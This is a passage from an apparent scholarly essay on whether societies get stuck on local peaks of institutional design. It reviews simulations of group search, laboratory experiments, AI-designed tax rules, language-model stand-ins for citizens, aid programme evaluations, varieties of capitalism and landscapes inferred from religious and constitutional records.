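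The grid is also not an NK landscape, because the program puts the peaks in directly, each society has only two features, and nothing in the model represents one institution affecting another. The simulation therefore can't test Gaus's claim that The Choice becomes almost certain as institutions grow more numerous and more interdependent. The closest it comes is varying the number of peaks, which makes little difference to the main results once there are more than about nine.

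We can still compare how much a society loses by getting stuck on each kind of landscape. *Effect of group organization on the performance of cooperative processes* (Reia and Fontanari, 2016) used an NK landscape with N at 16, K at 5 and 296 peaks. Its average local peak has 81% of the value of the best state, while the average state has 60%, so a typical local peak is about halfway up from an average state to the ideal. The same calculation gives 63% for a smaller landscape with 50 peaks in *Mobility helps problem-solving systems to avoid Groupthink* (Gomes, Reia and colleagues, 2018). Problem solvers who get stuck on the grid start at an average of 24% and end at 58%, about 45% of the way to the ideal. The three results are fairly similar even though the landscapes are very different. However, as Reia and Fontanari note, local peaks on very large NK landscapes can be hardly better than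 a random state.

Hankins and colleagues want other researchers to change these assumptions one at a time. They suggest simulating societies that are unsure where the ideal is and experiment to find out, and societies that follow a series of provisional ideals within their range of vision, as Carroll proposed. People could disagree about the value of a state, or revise their view of it as they get closer. The terrain could have sharper drops, fewer connections between states, or long-distance links that allow a revolution in one step. The version with an uncertain ideal would be most relevant to Gaus's argument.

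### Societies that copy one another

The simulated societies never learn from one another, although real governments often copy policies from abroad. Copying could help problem solvers a great deal. Suppose ten societies start at random points, and each has an independent 35% chance of finding the ideal alone. The chance that at least one finds it is about 99%, and the others could then copy its institutions, even if no society knew in advance where the ideal was. Real countries are less independent, since many start with similar institutions, and copying a very different society would be harder than copying a similar one.

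The benefit also depends on when they copy. In the example of the land register, banks and courts, a country with only courts (48) can reach the ideal one step at a time. If it first copies a neighbour that has only banks (55), it gains seven points, but then both countries are stuck on the local peak and neither finds the ideal.

David Lazer and Allan Friedman found the same effect in 2007, in a simulation of groups whose members copied the best solution they could see. Groups did worse in the long run when members could see everyone else than when they could see only a few neighbours. In a later experiment with human participants, however, well-connected groups did better.

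Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, showed that both results are possible on the same kind of landscape. They simulated groups of 100 searchers on NK landscapes with fifteen features. In each of 200 rounds, each searcher looked at the solutions of a few others and considered one of them. The searcher adopted that solution if it was better than its own, and otherwise tried changing a single feature. In some groups, searchers considered the best solution they saw, and in others, the most common one.

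With K at 0, every group found the ideal, and those that copied the best solution were the fastest. With K at 7, the same groups led at first, but soon all their members had the same solution on a local peak. Groups that copied the most common solution among three others did best in the end. They converged more slowly, which gave their members time to find something better, and a rare but superior solution could still spread. They also beat searchers who never copied anyone, so independence alone doesn't explain their advantage.

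Searchers who copied the best solution did better in sparse networks, as in Lazer and Friedman's simulation, while those who copied the most common solution did better in dense networks, as in the human experiment. Barkoczi and Galesic suggest that the people in that experiment did something similar to copying the majority, although their exact rule is unknown. A group seems to do best when either the network or the rule speeds up copying and the other slows it down.

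### Why large groups get trapped

A series of studies by the Brazilian physicist José Fontanari and his colleagues explains how copying traps a group. The simulated searchers sometimes copy one feature from the best solution they can see, and sometimes change a feature at random, even if this makes their solution worse. The random changes ensure that a group always finds the ideal eventually, so the researchers measure how many attempts it takes.

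Copying one feature at a time is safer than copying everything. If the country with courts first copies its neighbour's banks, it has a value of 53, and it can then reach the ideal by adding a register. Reia and Fontanari warn that searchers who copy whole solutions may stay on a local peak permanently.

On the landscape with 50 peaks and twelve features, searchers who work independently need about 4,600 attempts in total, more than the 4,096 possible solutions. A group of about twelve searchers who can all see one another does much better. But in the study by Gomes and colleagues, larger groups with many connections could take far longer than independent searchers. In a large group, several members may hold copies of the leader's solution. If the leader makes a random change that starts to move it off a local peak, its new solution is usually worse than the copies, so it soon imitates one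 and returns to the peak.

The loss of variety was visible in individual runs. At the start, two searchers differed on average in six of the twelve features, but in a group of 53 that had become trapped, they differed in only about three. When the physicists let the searchers move around, so that the leader often lost contact with its copies, the group kept its variety and always did better than independent searchers if the moves were long enough. Moving around was slightly harmful on a landscape with one peak, where a searcher with a high value is close to the ideal, so it makes sense to stay near the leader.

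Other studies point the same way:

- In *Influence of network topology on cooperative problem-solving systems* (Fontanari and Rodrigues, 2015), dense and centralised networks helped groups of any size on smooth landscapes, but only small groups on rugged ones.
- In *Impact of centrality on cooperative processes* (2016), searchers on a landscape with one peak did best by copying at every opportunity. As the problem became harder, the best rate of copying fell toward zero.
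- In *Social learning moderates the tradeoffs between efficiency, stability, and equity* (2025), a simulation of group foraging, searchers were most efficient when their differences lasted for a while and then disappeared.

The studies agree less about whether it helps to divide a group into clusters. Reia and Fontanari compared three networks, each with 125 searchers and 394 links. The one made of tightly knit clusters escaped local peaks most easily, even though it also had a very well-connected searcher at its centre. But Fontanari and Rodrigues had found that clusters made almost no difference except under a narrow range of conditions. The group did badly if the central searcher ignored everyone else or copied them constantly. If large, widely imitated countries are in a similar position, the rest of the world would benefit if they kept learning from smaller ones.

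A government or an international organisation could also influence who learns from whom. Reia, Gomes and Fontanari (2019), in *Policies for allocation of information in task-oriented groups*, compared letting successful searchers observe more of the others, letting unsuccessful ones do so, and treating everyone equally. In small groups, equal treatment was best on both smooth and rugged landscapes. In larger groups, favouring the successful was best on smooth landscapes but sometimes did very badly on rugged ones. Favouring the unsuccessful was never best, although it might seem a natural way to preserve variety.

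These results affect Barrett's suggestion that regions try different policies and copy what works. Regions should copy the leader immediately if the landscape has one peak, but if it has many, they may do better to continue their own experiments for a time, even after one region has pulled ahead. They could also copy one part of the leader's policy at a time, or look at what several successful regions have in common. Nobody can translate a round of simulated search into years, so how long a region should wait before copying the leader is still a matter of judgement.

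## Controlled experiments with people and with AI stand-ins

In a simulation, the researcher chooses the rule by which searchers copy one another, and that rule largely determines whether a well-connected group does better or worse. In a laboratory experiment, people decide for themselves whom to copy and when to try something new, but the experimenter still knows where the highest peak is and can measure how far short of it each group falls.

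### Guessing numbers and drilling for oil

*Propagation of Innovations in Networked Groups* (2008), by Winter Mason, Andy Jones and Robert Goldstone, reports an early experiment of this kind. Groups guessed numbers from 0 to 100 over fifteen rounds. A hidden curve set the score for each guess, and players saw their own scores and those of their neighbours in a network. When the curve had one peak, groups did best if everyone could see everyone else. When it had three peaks of different heights, they did better in a "small-world" network, where most links join close neighbours and a few reach across the group. This fitted Lazer and Friedman's simulations, in which slower communication kept more people searching.

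Mason and Duncan Watts got the opposite result in *Collaborative learning in networks* (2012), a series of 256 online experiments. In each experiment, sixteen players searched a map of a desert for oil. In each of fifteen rounds, each player chose a place to drill, then saw where three neighbours had drilled and how much they had found. Mason and Watts used eight networks, which differed in the average number of links between two players. They chose a landscape that was supposed to reward slow communication, but groups with shorter average paths between players still earned more.

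*Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) reanalysed 232 of these games. The average path between players ranged from 2.2 to 3.9 links across the networks, and each extra link lowered a group's average payoff by about 4.65 points. That is a difference of nearly eight points between the networks with the shortest and longest paths. A slope this steep would arise by chance about 1% of the time if each game counts as a separate observation, but about 8% of the time if each network does, since that leaves only eight observations.

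The players copied much less than most simulated searchers do. After the first round, only 54% of their choices were close to a place where a neighbour had just drilled. By the last round, two players were still about ten squares apart on average, compared with 43 at the start. Players who drilled near a neighbour's well, but not exactly on it, were still exploring. Mason and Watts thought that this partial and inexact copying preserved enough variety for fast communication to be useful.

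### Potions in pairs

Separation helped again in a different task. In *Partial Connectivity Increases Cultural Accumulation within Groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016), students mixed six virtual ingredients to find a cure for a virus. Their mixtures became ingredients for better ones along two separate lines of discovery, and the best cures required the final products of both lines.

Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?* reports that the participants were 144 students in groups of six. In some groups, everyone could see everyone else's mixtures. The others worked as three pairs and changed partners twice. Electronic Specifier's *More connectivity does not always lead to more complex technology* reports that 58% of the partly connected groups found the most complex cures, while none of the fully connected groups did. If Derex and Boyd divided the 24 groups evenly, seven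 of the twelve partly connected groups succeeded and none of the twelve fully connected groups did, a difference that would arise by chance less than once in 200 times.

The fully connected students copied whoever was doing best, so their groups soon had little variety left. A group that had advanced along one line would have had to go back to weak mixtures to start the other, which is the same kind of valley that keeps a society on a local peak. The pairs could finish different lines because they didn't see each other's early successes. But they also needed to change partners, because a pair with only one finished line could not have made the best cure. Derex and Boyd warned that small isolated groups may lose knowledge they already have.

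Even people who want to copy a success may not be able to. In *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, an earlier experiment by Derex and Boyd, some players could see which resources had gone into an item and could easily reproduce it. Others had only part of this information and had to infer the rest. Governments often have partial information too, because they can see another country's low crime rate more easily than the full set of laws and customs that produced it.

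Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, had groups of professional data scientists compete on a more realistic problem, building statistical models. In some groups, everyone could see everyone else's current solution, while in the others, each member saw only the solutions of four neighbours in a ring. Across sixteen competitions, the less connected groups consistently found better solutions.

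### Why the tasks disagree

Brackbill and Centola's participants adopted a solution only if it was better than their own. This is close to the rule in Lazer and Friedman's simulation, so the agreement between their results is unsurprising. The players in the oil game did not follow this rule. Barkoczi and Galesic had shown in simulations that how people copy can reverse the effect of a network. The experiments are consistent with that, although none varied both the copying rule and the network.

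Scoring may matter just as much. Every round counted towards the score in the oil game, while Derex and Boyd compared the most advanced cures that groups discovered. Suppose one group averages 30 points for three rounds and then settles on a peak worth 80 for the other twelve. Another averages 40 while exploring for nine rounds and then spends six rounds at the ideal, worth 100. The first group averages 70 points overall and the second 64, even though only the second found the ideal. An experimenter who adds up every round will favour fast communication more than one who looks only at where groups end up. Reformers face the same question when they decide how much weight to give the generations living through a transition.

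Whether a tightly knit network helps also depends on the kind of work. In *Facts and Figuring* (2014), networks of sixteen people pieced together clues to predict the details of a terrorist attack. Members of tightly knit clusters gathered more varied information than people in other networks, but came up with less varied theories about what it meant. The members of a tax reform commission could likewise collect evidence from many countries but all interpret it the same way.

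*Copy or collaborate?* (2025) describes a simulation that distinguishes copying a finished solution from working on one together. Sparse networks did better when searchers mostly copied, and dense networks did better when they mostly combined their skills. Groups in dense networks could get both benefits by collaborating first and copying later.

Landscapes may differ in ways that a count of peaks leaves out. Vuculescu, Pedersen and colleagues (2019), in *Human search in a fitness landscape*, argue that the ratio of K to N is a poor measure of a problem's difficulty because it doesn't show whether level ground connects the peaks, or whether most slopes lead searchers away from the best solution. They describe an older measure, the correlation between each solution's value and its distance from the best solution. When the correlation is below −0.15, value generally rises as a searcher approaches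 the best solution. Near zero, value gives little guidance, and above 0.15 it is misleading.

By this measure, the invented country that can set up a land register, banks and courts has an easy landscape, with a correlation of about −0.73. Yet if it starts with none of them and makes one improvement at a time, it gets stuck after opening banks. A landscape that is easy overall can therefore still trap a particular society, depending on where that society is. Researchers also need to know the ideal to calculate the correlation, so they can use it to compare laboratory tasks but not to find out which task a real society resembles.

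### Habits carried from one game to another

In all of these experiments, the researchers decided in advance how the parts of a solution would interact. Bednar, Chen and colleagues, including Page, asked in *Behavioral Spillovers and Cognitive Load in Multiple Games* (2010) whether institutions interact simply because the same people live under them. They recruited 212 University of Michigan students to play simple two-person games for money. Some played one game with one partner. Others played two different games at the same time with two different partners, so nothing in the rules connected the games. Each session lasted at least 200 rounds.

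In each game, each player chooses to cooperate or act selfishly. The table shows the points they earn and how often they reached the pattern that is best for the pair.

| Game | Both cooperate | Both selfish | One of each (cooperative, selfish) | Best pattern | Frequency alone | Frequency beside another game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 7 each | 4 each | 2, 10 | Both cooperate | 56% | 41% |
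| Strong alternation | 7 each | 5 each | 4, 14 | Take turns being selfish | 71% | 45% |
| Weak alternation | 7 each | 5 each | 4, 11 | Take turns being selfish | 36% | 24% |
| Self-interest | 7 each | 10 each | 2, 9 | Both selfish | 99.9% | 99.1% |

In the three harder games, players achieved the best pattern 54% of the time when they played a single game and 36% when they played two. Mental overload may explain some of this drop, but players also seemed to carry habits from one game into the other. They were selfish in 46% of prisoner's dilemma rounds when their other game was self-interest, compared with 23% when it was strong alternation. Overload can't easily explain this difference, because the self-interest game is so simple that players took well under a second per round. In weak alternation, both players cooperated 31% of the time when their other game was the prisoner's dilemma and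 11% when it was strong alternation.

The evidence is stronger for the cooperation result than for the selfishness result. If there were no real effect, the first would arise by chance about 2% of the time and the second about 10% of the time. The team made many comparisons, most with about six independent groups on each side.

Such effects can create local peaks only if the same change helps in one setting and harms in another, and Bednar and colleagues' results contain a hint of this. They measured the share of the available gains that players captured across both games combined. When one game was self-interest, players captured 86% if the other was weak alternation and 80% if it was the prisoner's dilemma. When one game was strong alternation, they captured 57% with weak alternation and 66% with the prisoner's dilemma. The better choice of a second institution would therefore depend on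 the first. Neither gap is statistically reliable, since chance would produce the first about 11% of the time and the second about 23%, but a larger experiment could test whether they are real.

If the effect is real, reformers can't find all the connections between institutions by reading the laws. A competitive school system might change how people behave in a cooperative health service, even if the two share no budget or officials. The early results of a reform would also partly reflect habits that people formed under other rules.

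### Rules designed by algorithms

Human experiments are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried letting algorithms search for rules. *The AI Economist* (2020, journal version 2022), by Stephan Zheng, Alexander Trott and colleagues at Salesforce, simulates workers who gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. The workers learn by trial and error to earn more with less effort. A second algorithm sets their income tax rates and learns which rates maximise equality multiplied by productivity.

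In the 2020 version, this score was 16% higher than under a well-known tax formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The algorithm's tax schedule set a high rate on the largest incomes and a lower one on those just below. Workers learned to avoid tax by alternating between high and low incomes. When human players tried a schedule designed by the algorithm, it balanced equality and productivity only about as well as Saez's formula.

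These simulated workers had no experience of any existing tax system, and the algorithm could in principle test one unlike any real system. But the workers were much simpler than the people who would live under it. They cared only about income and effort, and they couldn't vote, organise or resent their neighbours.

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Raphael Koster, Jan Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind used human players and AI imitations of them to design and test a rule for dividing money. Four players received unequal amounts of money and chose how much to put in a shared fund. The fund grew, and a rule then divided it among them. The team trained neural networks to imitate people who had already played, and an algorithm used these imitations to search for the rule that would win the most votes. New human players then tried the algorithm's rule and a rival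 rule, and voted between them.

The algorithm's rule won a majority against the main alternatives, including equal shares and payments in proportion to contributions. It rewarded players mainly for the fraction of their own money they gave, so a poor player who gave most of a small sum did well. Players who kept most of their money got very little back.

The search relied on behaviour that people had shown under earlier rules, but in the final test real people played under the new rule for a few rounds before judging it. This test is a small version of the oracle that Page was looking for, but it works only for rules that can be tried in a short game. It also measures which rule people like after a few rounds, when they could not know how they would feel about it after years.

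### Simulated citizens

Language models can simulate people with occupations, families and political opinions. In *LLM Economist* (2025), Seth Karten and colleagues gave up to a hundred simulated workers personal profiles based on US census statistics. Another language model, the planner, proposed tax schedules, and in one version the workers voted periodically. The planner's schedules produced more total welfare than Saez's formula did in the same simulation. However, the planner started from current US tax brackets and the workers resembled current Americans, so the search stayed close to existing society.

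Testing a tax on simulated citizens is informative only if they behave like real ones. Joon Sung Park and colleagues tested how well simulations match real people in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). They interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered survey questions as that person. The simulations matched people's answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers when they took the survey again two weeks later.

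A larger set of tests was less encouraging. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues (2025) compared such digital twins with real people in nineteen studies covering 164 outcomes. The correlation between a person's answers and their twin's averaged only about 0.2, and the twins' answers varied less than the people's. The two results aren't directly comparable, because a simulation can often match someone's answer by giving a common one, while a high correlation requires it to predict how people's answers differ.

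The closest thing to a test of AI stand-ins in unfamiliar situations is *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), in which Marcel Binz and colleagues trained a language model called Centaur on the choices of more than 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur also predicted choices in experiments that differed from its training data, such as one with three gambling machines instead of two, so it did more than repeat recorded behaviour. But adding a gambling machine is a very small change compared with abolishing private employment, and nobody has data on how people would behave after that.

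A simulated society must also reproduce how people interact, which the survey tests don't measure. He and colleagues had sixteen copies of gpt-oss-120b, a language model OpenAI released in 2025, play the oil game on sixty new landscapes and all eight of Mason and Watts's networks. They compared the models with a statistical program that estimates the shape of the landscape from the points available to it and picks the most promising place to look next.

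| Player | Choices close to a neighbour's last choice | Correlation between a player's copying and payoff | Games in which a group came within a point of the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 54% | 0.69 | Not comparable |
| Language model, ordinary instructions | 77% | 0.25 | 25–54% |
| Language model, told to start at random | 86% | 0.42 | 62–76% |
| Statistical program | 74–75% | 0.87–0.90 | 91–99% |

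With ordinary instructions, the models started at the exact centre of the map in 7,677 of 7,680 cases, so sixteen searchers usually learned the value of only one square from their first choices. Adding one sentence that told them to choose their first square at random raised the average payoff by 9.4 points, while the choice of network changed it by less than three. Well-connected groups did significantly better only with the added sentence, so a researcher could have reported that the models do or don't reproduce the human result, depending on the instructions used.

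In both versions, the models ended only two or three squares apart, compared with ten for people. Groups of such models would therefore understate how much variety a human society keeps, and that variety helps groups move off local peaks. He and colleagues tested one model with one basic set of instructions, so newer models may behave differently. Still, a thousand simulated citizens running on the same model may all share its mistakes.

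Simulated citizens seem most useful for studying reforms in the neighbourhood of our current society, where researchers can compare some predictions with what people do. Their detailed answers about a distant society could lead readers to overestimate how much is known about it. A model can describe what a nurse in Ohio would think of a world without wages, but nobody can yet check whether the description is right.

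### Minutes and generations

Even experiments with real people may measure only a first reaction. In *Long-Run Learning in Games of Cooperation*, Mason, Suri and Watts (2014) note that most studies of cooperation last a few hours at most, and many consist of one game. They analysed 571 experiments with three games over two years. In a standard game where players contribute to a common fund, people became less generous on average as they gained experience. Someone designing an institution based on the first hour of play would therefore have expected too much generosity.

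Short experiments are better at showing that a mechanism can occur than at predicting how large its effect would be in a real society, because nobody knows how many rounds of a game correspond to a year of politics. Derex and Boyd's students lost variety when they copied one another, and that didn't take generations. If Bednar and colleagues' students picked up habits within ninety minutes, people who have lived under the same institutions for decades could plausibly have much stronger ones.

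Players also cannot change the rules of these games. A real institution changes who has money and influence, and those people help decide what happens next. Children who grow up under it may never learn the habits that the previous institution required. In Derex and Boyd's experiment, a pair that had finished one line of discovery could not stop other students from exploring the second, whereas an industry that profits from an existing law can pay lobbyists to block trials of alternatives.

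## Whether real institutions form a rugged landscape

Gaus's argument works only if real institutions depend on one another so that some changes are harmful alone but beneficial together. Researchers have looked for this pattern in aid programmes, rich economies, religions and constitutions, and their results vary a good deal with the size of what they measured.

### Three causes of interdependence

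Page has proposed three reasons why one institution's performance might depend on another. The first is information. Suppose officials at a university decide which professor teaches which class, and students bid for places with a currency the university gives them. The officials can see from the bids which professors students want, and use this to assign professors well. If the university stops the bidding, the officials lose this information, and it might be better to let the professors vote on the assignments. The best way to assign professors therefore depends on how students get their places.

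The second is habit, which the students in Bednar and colleagues' experiments seemed to carry from one game to another. If such habits were strong enough, societies that used only markets, only officials or only votes would each be on a local peak, because any single institution of a different type would have to work with people who had learned the wrong behaviour for it.

Institutions can also protect one another. In a federation, courts and provincial governments can resist a national government that exceeds its powers. How much power a president can safely have therefore depends on how independent the courts and provinces are.

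The Ostroms' fieldwork, which Gaus cited, has more everyday examples. Elinor Ostrom studied communities that share irrigation water, fisheries and forests. A limit on how much water each farmer may take does little good if nobody watches the canal, and a guard has nothing to enforce if there is no limit. Case studies like hers establish that some rules work only in combination, but they can't show how common such rules are or how much a society loses by changing them one at a time.

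### A job agency in Peru

Nadel and Pritchett (2016), in *Searching for the Devil in the Details*, describe how one small organisation discovered this kind of dependence. Sara Nadel, a doctoral student at Harvard, wanted to know why educated young Peruvians from poor families couldn't get jobs with formal employers, even though these employers were complaining that they couldn't find talent. Between 2001 and 2012, the number of Peruvians with higher education rose by 98% and the number of formal jobs by only 38%. Nadel suspected that employers could no longer tell from a degree who was good. She started a recruitment firm, Farolito, which tested applicants' skills and gave employers the results.

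The test was useless unless enough good applicants took it, and her theory didn't explain how to attract them. The firm had to learn that by changing details. It accepted applications by text message, advertised jobs under the employer's name instead of its own, and began inviting people to the test less than a day in advance because they found it hard to plan ahead.

The firm's records allow a rough check on the last of these changes. In two rounds with longer notice, 54% of the people who finished an application took the test, compared with 78% in three rounds with short notice. The short-notice rounds were in other cities, which may explain some of the difference.

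Nadel and Pritchett conclude that small changes to a programme can greatly change its results. Their records also contain large differences in results that the design can't explain. In the city of Piura, the firm used the same recorded methods for two rounds about a month apart, but 539 people completed the first form in one round and 97 in the other. Chimbote and Huánuco had the same methods as each other, but 20 people completed the form in Chimbote and 243 in Huánuco. Something else must have varied, perhaps the jobs on offer or the other work available in each city.

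A programme has too many such details for anyone to test every combination. Nadel and Pritchett write that ten elements with three options each make 1,000 possible designs. The correct figure is 3^10, or 59,049, the same as in Page's model of ten domains. The larger number strengthens this part of their argument.

### Quick changes against an early trial

Nadel and her co-author Lant Pritchett, a development economist, then simulated a job agency to find out how such an organisation should learn. The agency chooses one of six ways to attract applicants and one of six ways to screen them, for 36 possible designs. Each month, 1,000 people might apply for a job. A hire counts as a success if the person is good at the job and happy to stay. How well a screening method works depends on how the agency attracted the applicants.

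The simulation compares two ways of learning over two years, both starting from the same random design. With an early randomised trial, the agency spends the first year comparing its design with a neighbouring one that attracts applicants differently, and switches only if the other design does better by a statistically significant margin. It spends the second year testing a different screening method in the same way. With quick iteration, the agency compares its current design every month with one chosen at random from all the others, and keeps whichever did better, even if the difference might be luck.

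| Design | Successful hires per 100 people | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Average design | 10.2 | 0% |
| After an early trial | 12.2 | 36% |
| After quick iteration | 14.9 | 85% |
| Best possible design | 15.7 | 100% |

Quick iteration still outperformed the trial when Nadel and Pritchett made the landscape smoother or more rugged. Ruggedness had a larger effect on the risk of a bad outcome. The two methods' results varied about equally on the smoothest landscapes, but on the most rugged ones the standard deviation of the trial's results was more than four times that of quick iteration's.

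However, the two methods differ in more than speed. Quick iteration makes 24 comparisons instead of two. It can also jump to any design, so local peaks can't stop it, whereas the trial can only move to a neighbour. Quick iteration has roughly a 50% chance of trying the best design at some point. If each monthly comparison is accurate, the best of 25 random designs will on average beat about 96% of all designs, whether there are 36 of them or 59,049.

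Nadel and Pritchett expected the complaint that they had rigged the contest, and replied that real trials are often this slow and narrow. In a database of more than 600 evaluations compiled by the economist Eva Vivalt, the average study tested only 1.74 versions of a programme. That is a fair defence of their advice to try many versions before running a long trial on one.

The advice is harder to apply to a whole society. An agency can try a random combination of advertisement and test for one month and then drop it, but a country can't do this with its constitution. The simulated agency also learns at the end of each month which of its new employees will stay, and Nadel and Pritchett admit that this would take longer in reality.

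### Programmes with the same name

The simulation assumes a rugged landscape, so Nadel and Pritchett also looked for signs of one in evaluations of real programmes. If details matter little, programmes of the same type should have similar effects.

Similar programmes often don't have similar effects. In a review of primary schools in developing countries, the average effects of eleven types of programme on learning ranged from −0.01 to 0.15 standard deviations. Within just one type, programmes that used computers, the effects of 32 individual programmes ranged from −0.58 to 0.45. A single Indian study accounts for most of that range, because computer lessons raised scores by about 0.30 when they were held after school and lowered them by 0.58 when they were held during school.

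Four other studies found that extra textbooks did nothing for the typical child, and each had a different explanation. In a Kenyan study, the books were too difficult for most pupils. In another, schools put the books in storage. In a third, parents who expected free books bought fewer of their own. In the fourth, books helped only where teachers also received performance pay.

In Vivalt's database, the standard deviation of the results was 1.77 times the average effect for the median combination of programme and outcome. In medicine, the ratio is typically between 0.05 and 0.5. Someone who learned that a type of aid programme worked well on average would therefore know little about how the next programme of that type would do.

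This is good evidence that results are hard to predict, but weaker evidence of local peaks. Effects can differ because samples are small, places differ or one organisation is more competent than another. In one country, hiring contract teachers to reduce class sizes improved learning when a charity ran the programme but not when the government did. Results can also be fairly stable when the design stays the same. A programme that gave very poor households livestock, training, food or cash support, coaching, health education and a savings account succeeded in five of the six countries that tried it.

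The textbook study with performance pay comes closest to showing interdependence, since one measure worked only alongside another. But the books alone did not harm learning. A school system that bought them first would be on level ground, apart from the cost, and could add performance pay later. It would get stuck only if it dropped the books because an evaluation found no effect, much as the problem solvers in Hankins and colleagues' simulation stopped on plains. A government that keeps only what works immediately can therefore get stuck even when the landscape has no valley.

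### Two kinds of capitalism

At the level of whole economies, the best-known claim about interdependence comes from the political scientists Peter Hall and David Soskice, who divided rich countries into liberal market economies, such as the United States, and coordinated market economies, such as Germany. American firms depend on shareholders who may sell when profits fall, so they benefit from being able to cut staff quickly. German firms have had more patient owners, so they can promise secure jobs, which gives their workers more reason to learn skills that are useful in only one industry. A country that combined impatient shareholders with secure jobs would do worse than either.

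Hall and Gingerich (2009), in *Varieties of Capitalism and Institutional Complementarities in the Political Economy*, tested this on 20 rich countries from 1971 to 1997. They scored each country from 0 (markets) to 1 (coordination) on its labour relations, L, and on its corporate governance, G, which covers how owners finance and control firms. They then estimated how the scores affected annual growth in income per person. With other influences held at their averages, the model they chose to illustrate their results amounts to this:

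growth = 2.99 − 1.78L − 2.38G + 4.00LG

| | Market governance | Coordinated governance |
|---|---|---|
| **Market labour relations** | 2.99% | 0.61% |
| **Coordinated labour relations** | 1.21% | 2.83% |

The two matched systems are local peaks, and the two mixed systems form a valley between them. Suppose a fully coordinated country wants the slightly faster growth of the market system. If it changes corporate governance first and needs ten years to change labour relations, it would end up about 15% poorer than if it had done nothing. It would then need about a century to catch up, growing 0.16 percentage points a year faster.

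The valley is much less certain than the table suggests. Hall and Gingerich estimated four versions of the model, using two statistical methods, with and without political variables. In all four, coordination in one area was more favourable to growth when the other area was coordinated too, as their theory predicts. But institutions can complement each other in this economists' sense even on a landscape with one peak. The coordinated system is a local peak only if a country with coordinated labour relations would also lose by switching to market governance. The coefficients imply a loss of 1.62 points of growth in the version above, and of 0.44 and 0.09 points in two others. In the fourth, the country would gain 0.45 points, so the coordinated system isn't a peak.

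Hall and Gingerich's scores don't change over time, so their figures compare different countries rather than the same country before and after a reform. No country in the data crosses the valley from one peak to the other. Anything else that slowed growth in the mixed economies could produce the same pattern. The interaction stayed positive when they left out countries that were hard to classify, although in some versions it was no longer statistically significant.

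By contrast, Kenworthy (2006), in *Institutional Coherence and Macroeconomic Performance*, found little support for the idea that coherent systems had faster growth in output or employment. He studied 18 affluent countries from 1974 to 2000, using Hall and Gingerich's measure of coherence and one of his own. The two studies disagree despite covering a similar group of countries over mostly the same years, so there are probably too few rich countries to settle the matter statistically. Growth is also only one standard for judging a society, and the landscape would look different to the market socialist in Gaus's example.

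Matching institutions tend to occur together. Hall and Gingerich found correlations of 0.50 to 0.91 among practices in different parts of the economy, such as job training, social protection and cooperation between firms. This may be because countries keep the combinations that work. *Institutional complementarities in the dynamic comparative analysis of capitalism* suggests another explanation, because it treats institutions as social and political compromises made in particular historical conditions rather than as inputs to production. A labour movement strong enough to win secure jobs might also win limits on hostile takeovers, even if the combination did nothing for growth.

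If the combination works well, reformers who change one part make the economy worse. If it is a bargain, changing one part may improve the economy but anger people who can block the next reform. Amable (2009), who examined structural reforms in rich countries, adds that reforms themselves can complement one another, because each has effects outside its own area. A ministry that evaluates a labour reform only by its effects on the labour market could therefore miss much of what the reform does.

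### Landscapes inferred from history

Other researchers have tried to work out a landscape's shape from the combinations people have adopted. Poulsen and DeDeo (2022), in *Inferring Cultural Landscapes with the Inverse Ising Model*, used records of 407 religious groups, from the Bronze Age to the present. They chose twenty yes-or-no questions, such as whether a group had scriptures or believed that supernatural beings punish people. The answers allow more than a million combinations, nearly all of which are missing from the records.

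Their method comes from the physics of magnets. It assigns each combination a probability:

p = exp(E) / Z, where E = Σ h_a s_a + Σ J_ab s_a s_b

Each s is +1 for yes and −1 for no. Each feature has an h, which measures how much the landscape favours that feature by itself, and each pair of features has a J, which measures how strongly the two go together. Z makes the probabilities add up to one. With twenty features there are 20 values of h and 190 of J, which a computer adjusts to fit the records.

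Unlike simple correlations, the model can separate a feature's own appeal from the effects of the features it occurs with. For example, few of the groups buried goods with their dead, mainly because the custom fits badly with other features, such as written scriptures. Its h is slightly positive, so its rarity in the raw data is not evidence that the custom itself is hard to sustain.

The resulting landscape is rugged in some places and flat in others. The 150 most likely combinations account for 46% of the total probability. The largest cluster, with 19%, has a few sharp peaks and includes ancient Egyptian religion, many Islamic traditions and Catholic orders such as the Jesuits. Another cluster, with 13%, contains many Protestant groups and is flatter, like a floodplain, with many similar combinations that are about equally likely. A group in this cluster could change a belief or a ritual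 without becoming much less typical.

Height in this landscape measures how likely a combination of features is, not how good it is. Likely combinations may also be good if bad ones tend to die out, but a combination can also be common because a state imposed it or because many groups inherited it from the same ancestor. The Jesuits and the Cistercians are both Catholic orders, so their similarity is only weak evidence that the features they share suit each other. Poulsen and DeDeo show how to correct for uneven sampling across times and places, but did not apply the correction in this preliminary analysis.

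The formula also includes only pairs of institutions. In the invented country with a land register, banks and courts, the register's effects with banks alone and with courts alone suggest that adding it to both would gain 14 points, but it actually gains 47. A model built from pairs can therefore underestimate an untried combination of three institutions, and the ideal may well be such a combination.

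*Dilemmas and trade-offs in the diffusion of conventions* (2025) applies the same method to scientists' notation habits. It examines ten yes-or-no choices about how to abbreviate commands in LaTeX, a typesetting system, across 77,000 papers. The inferred landscape has four large peaks among 1,024 combinations. A completely random landscape of that size would average about 93 peaks, although that count would include small ones. One notation may be about as good as another, so the example also suggests that people can create peaks simply by imitating their colleagues.

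National constitutions are closer to what Gaus had in mind. Rutherford, Lupu and colleagues (2016), in *Inferring Mechanisms for Global Constitutional Progress*, studied when countries adopted 234 kinds of provision. They looked for the ranking of provisions that best matched the order of adoption across countries. Only 24% of the links between provisions contradicted the best ranking, compared with 50% if the order were random. A general mention of education came 8th and equal access to education 193rd. The right to form trade unions came before the right to equal pay.

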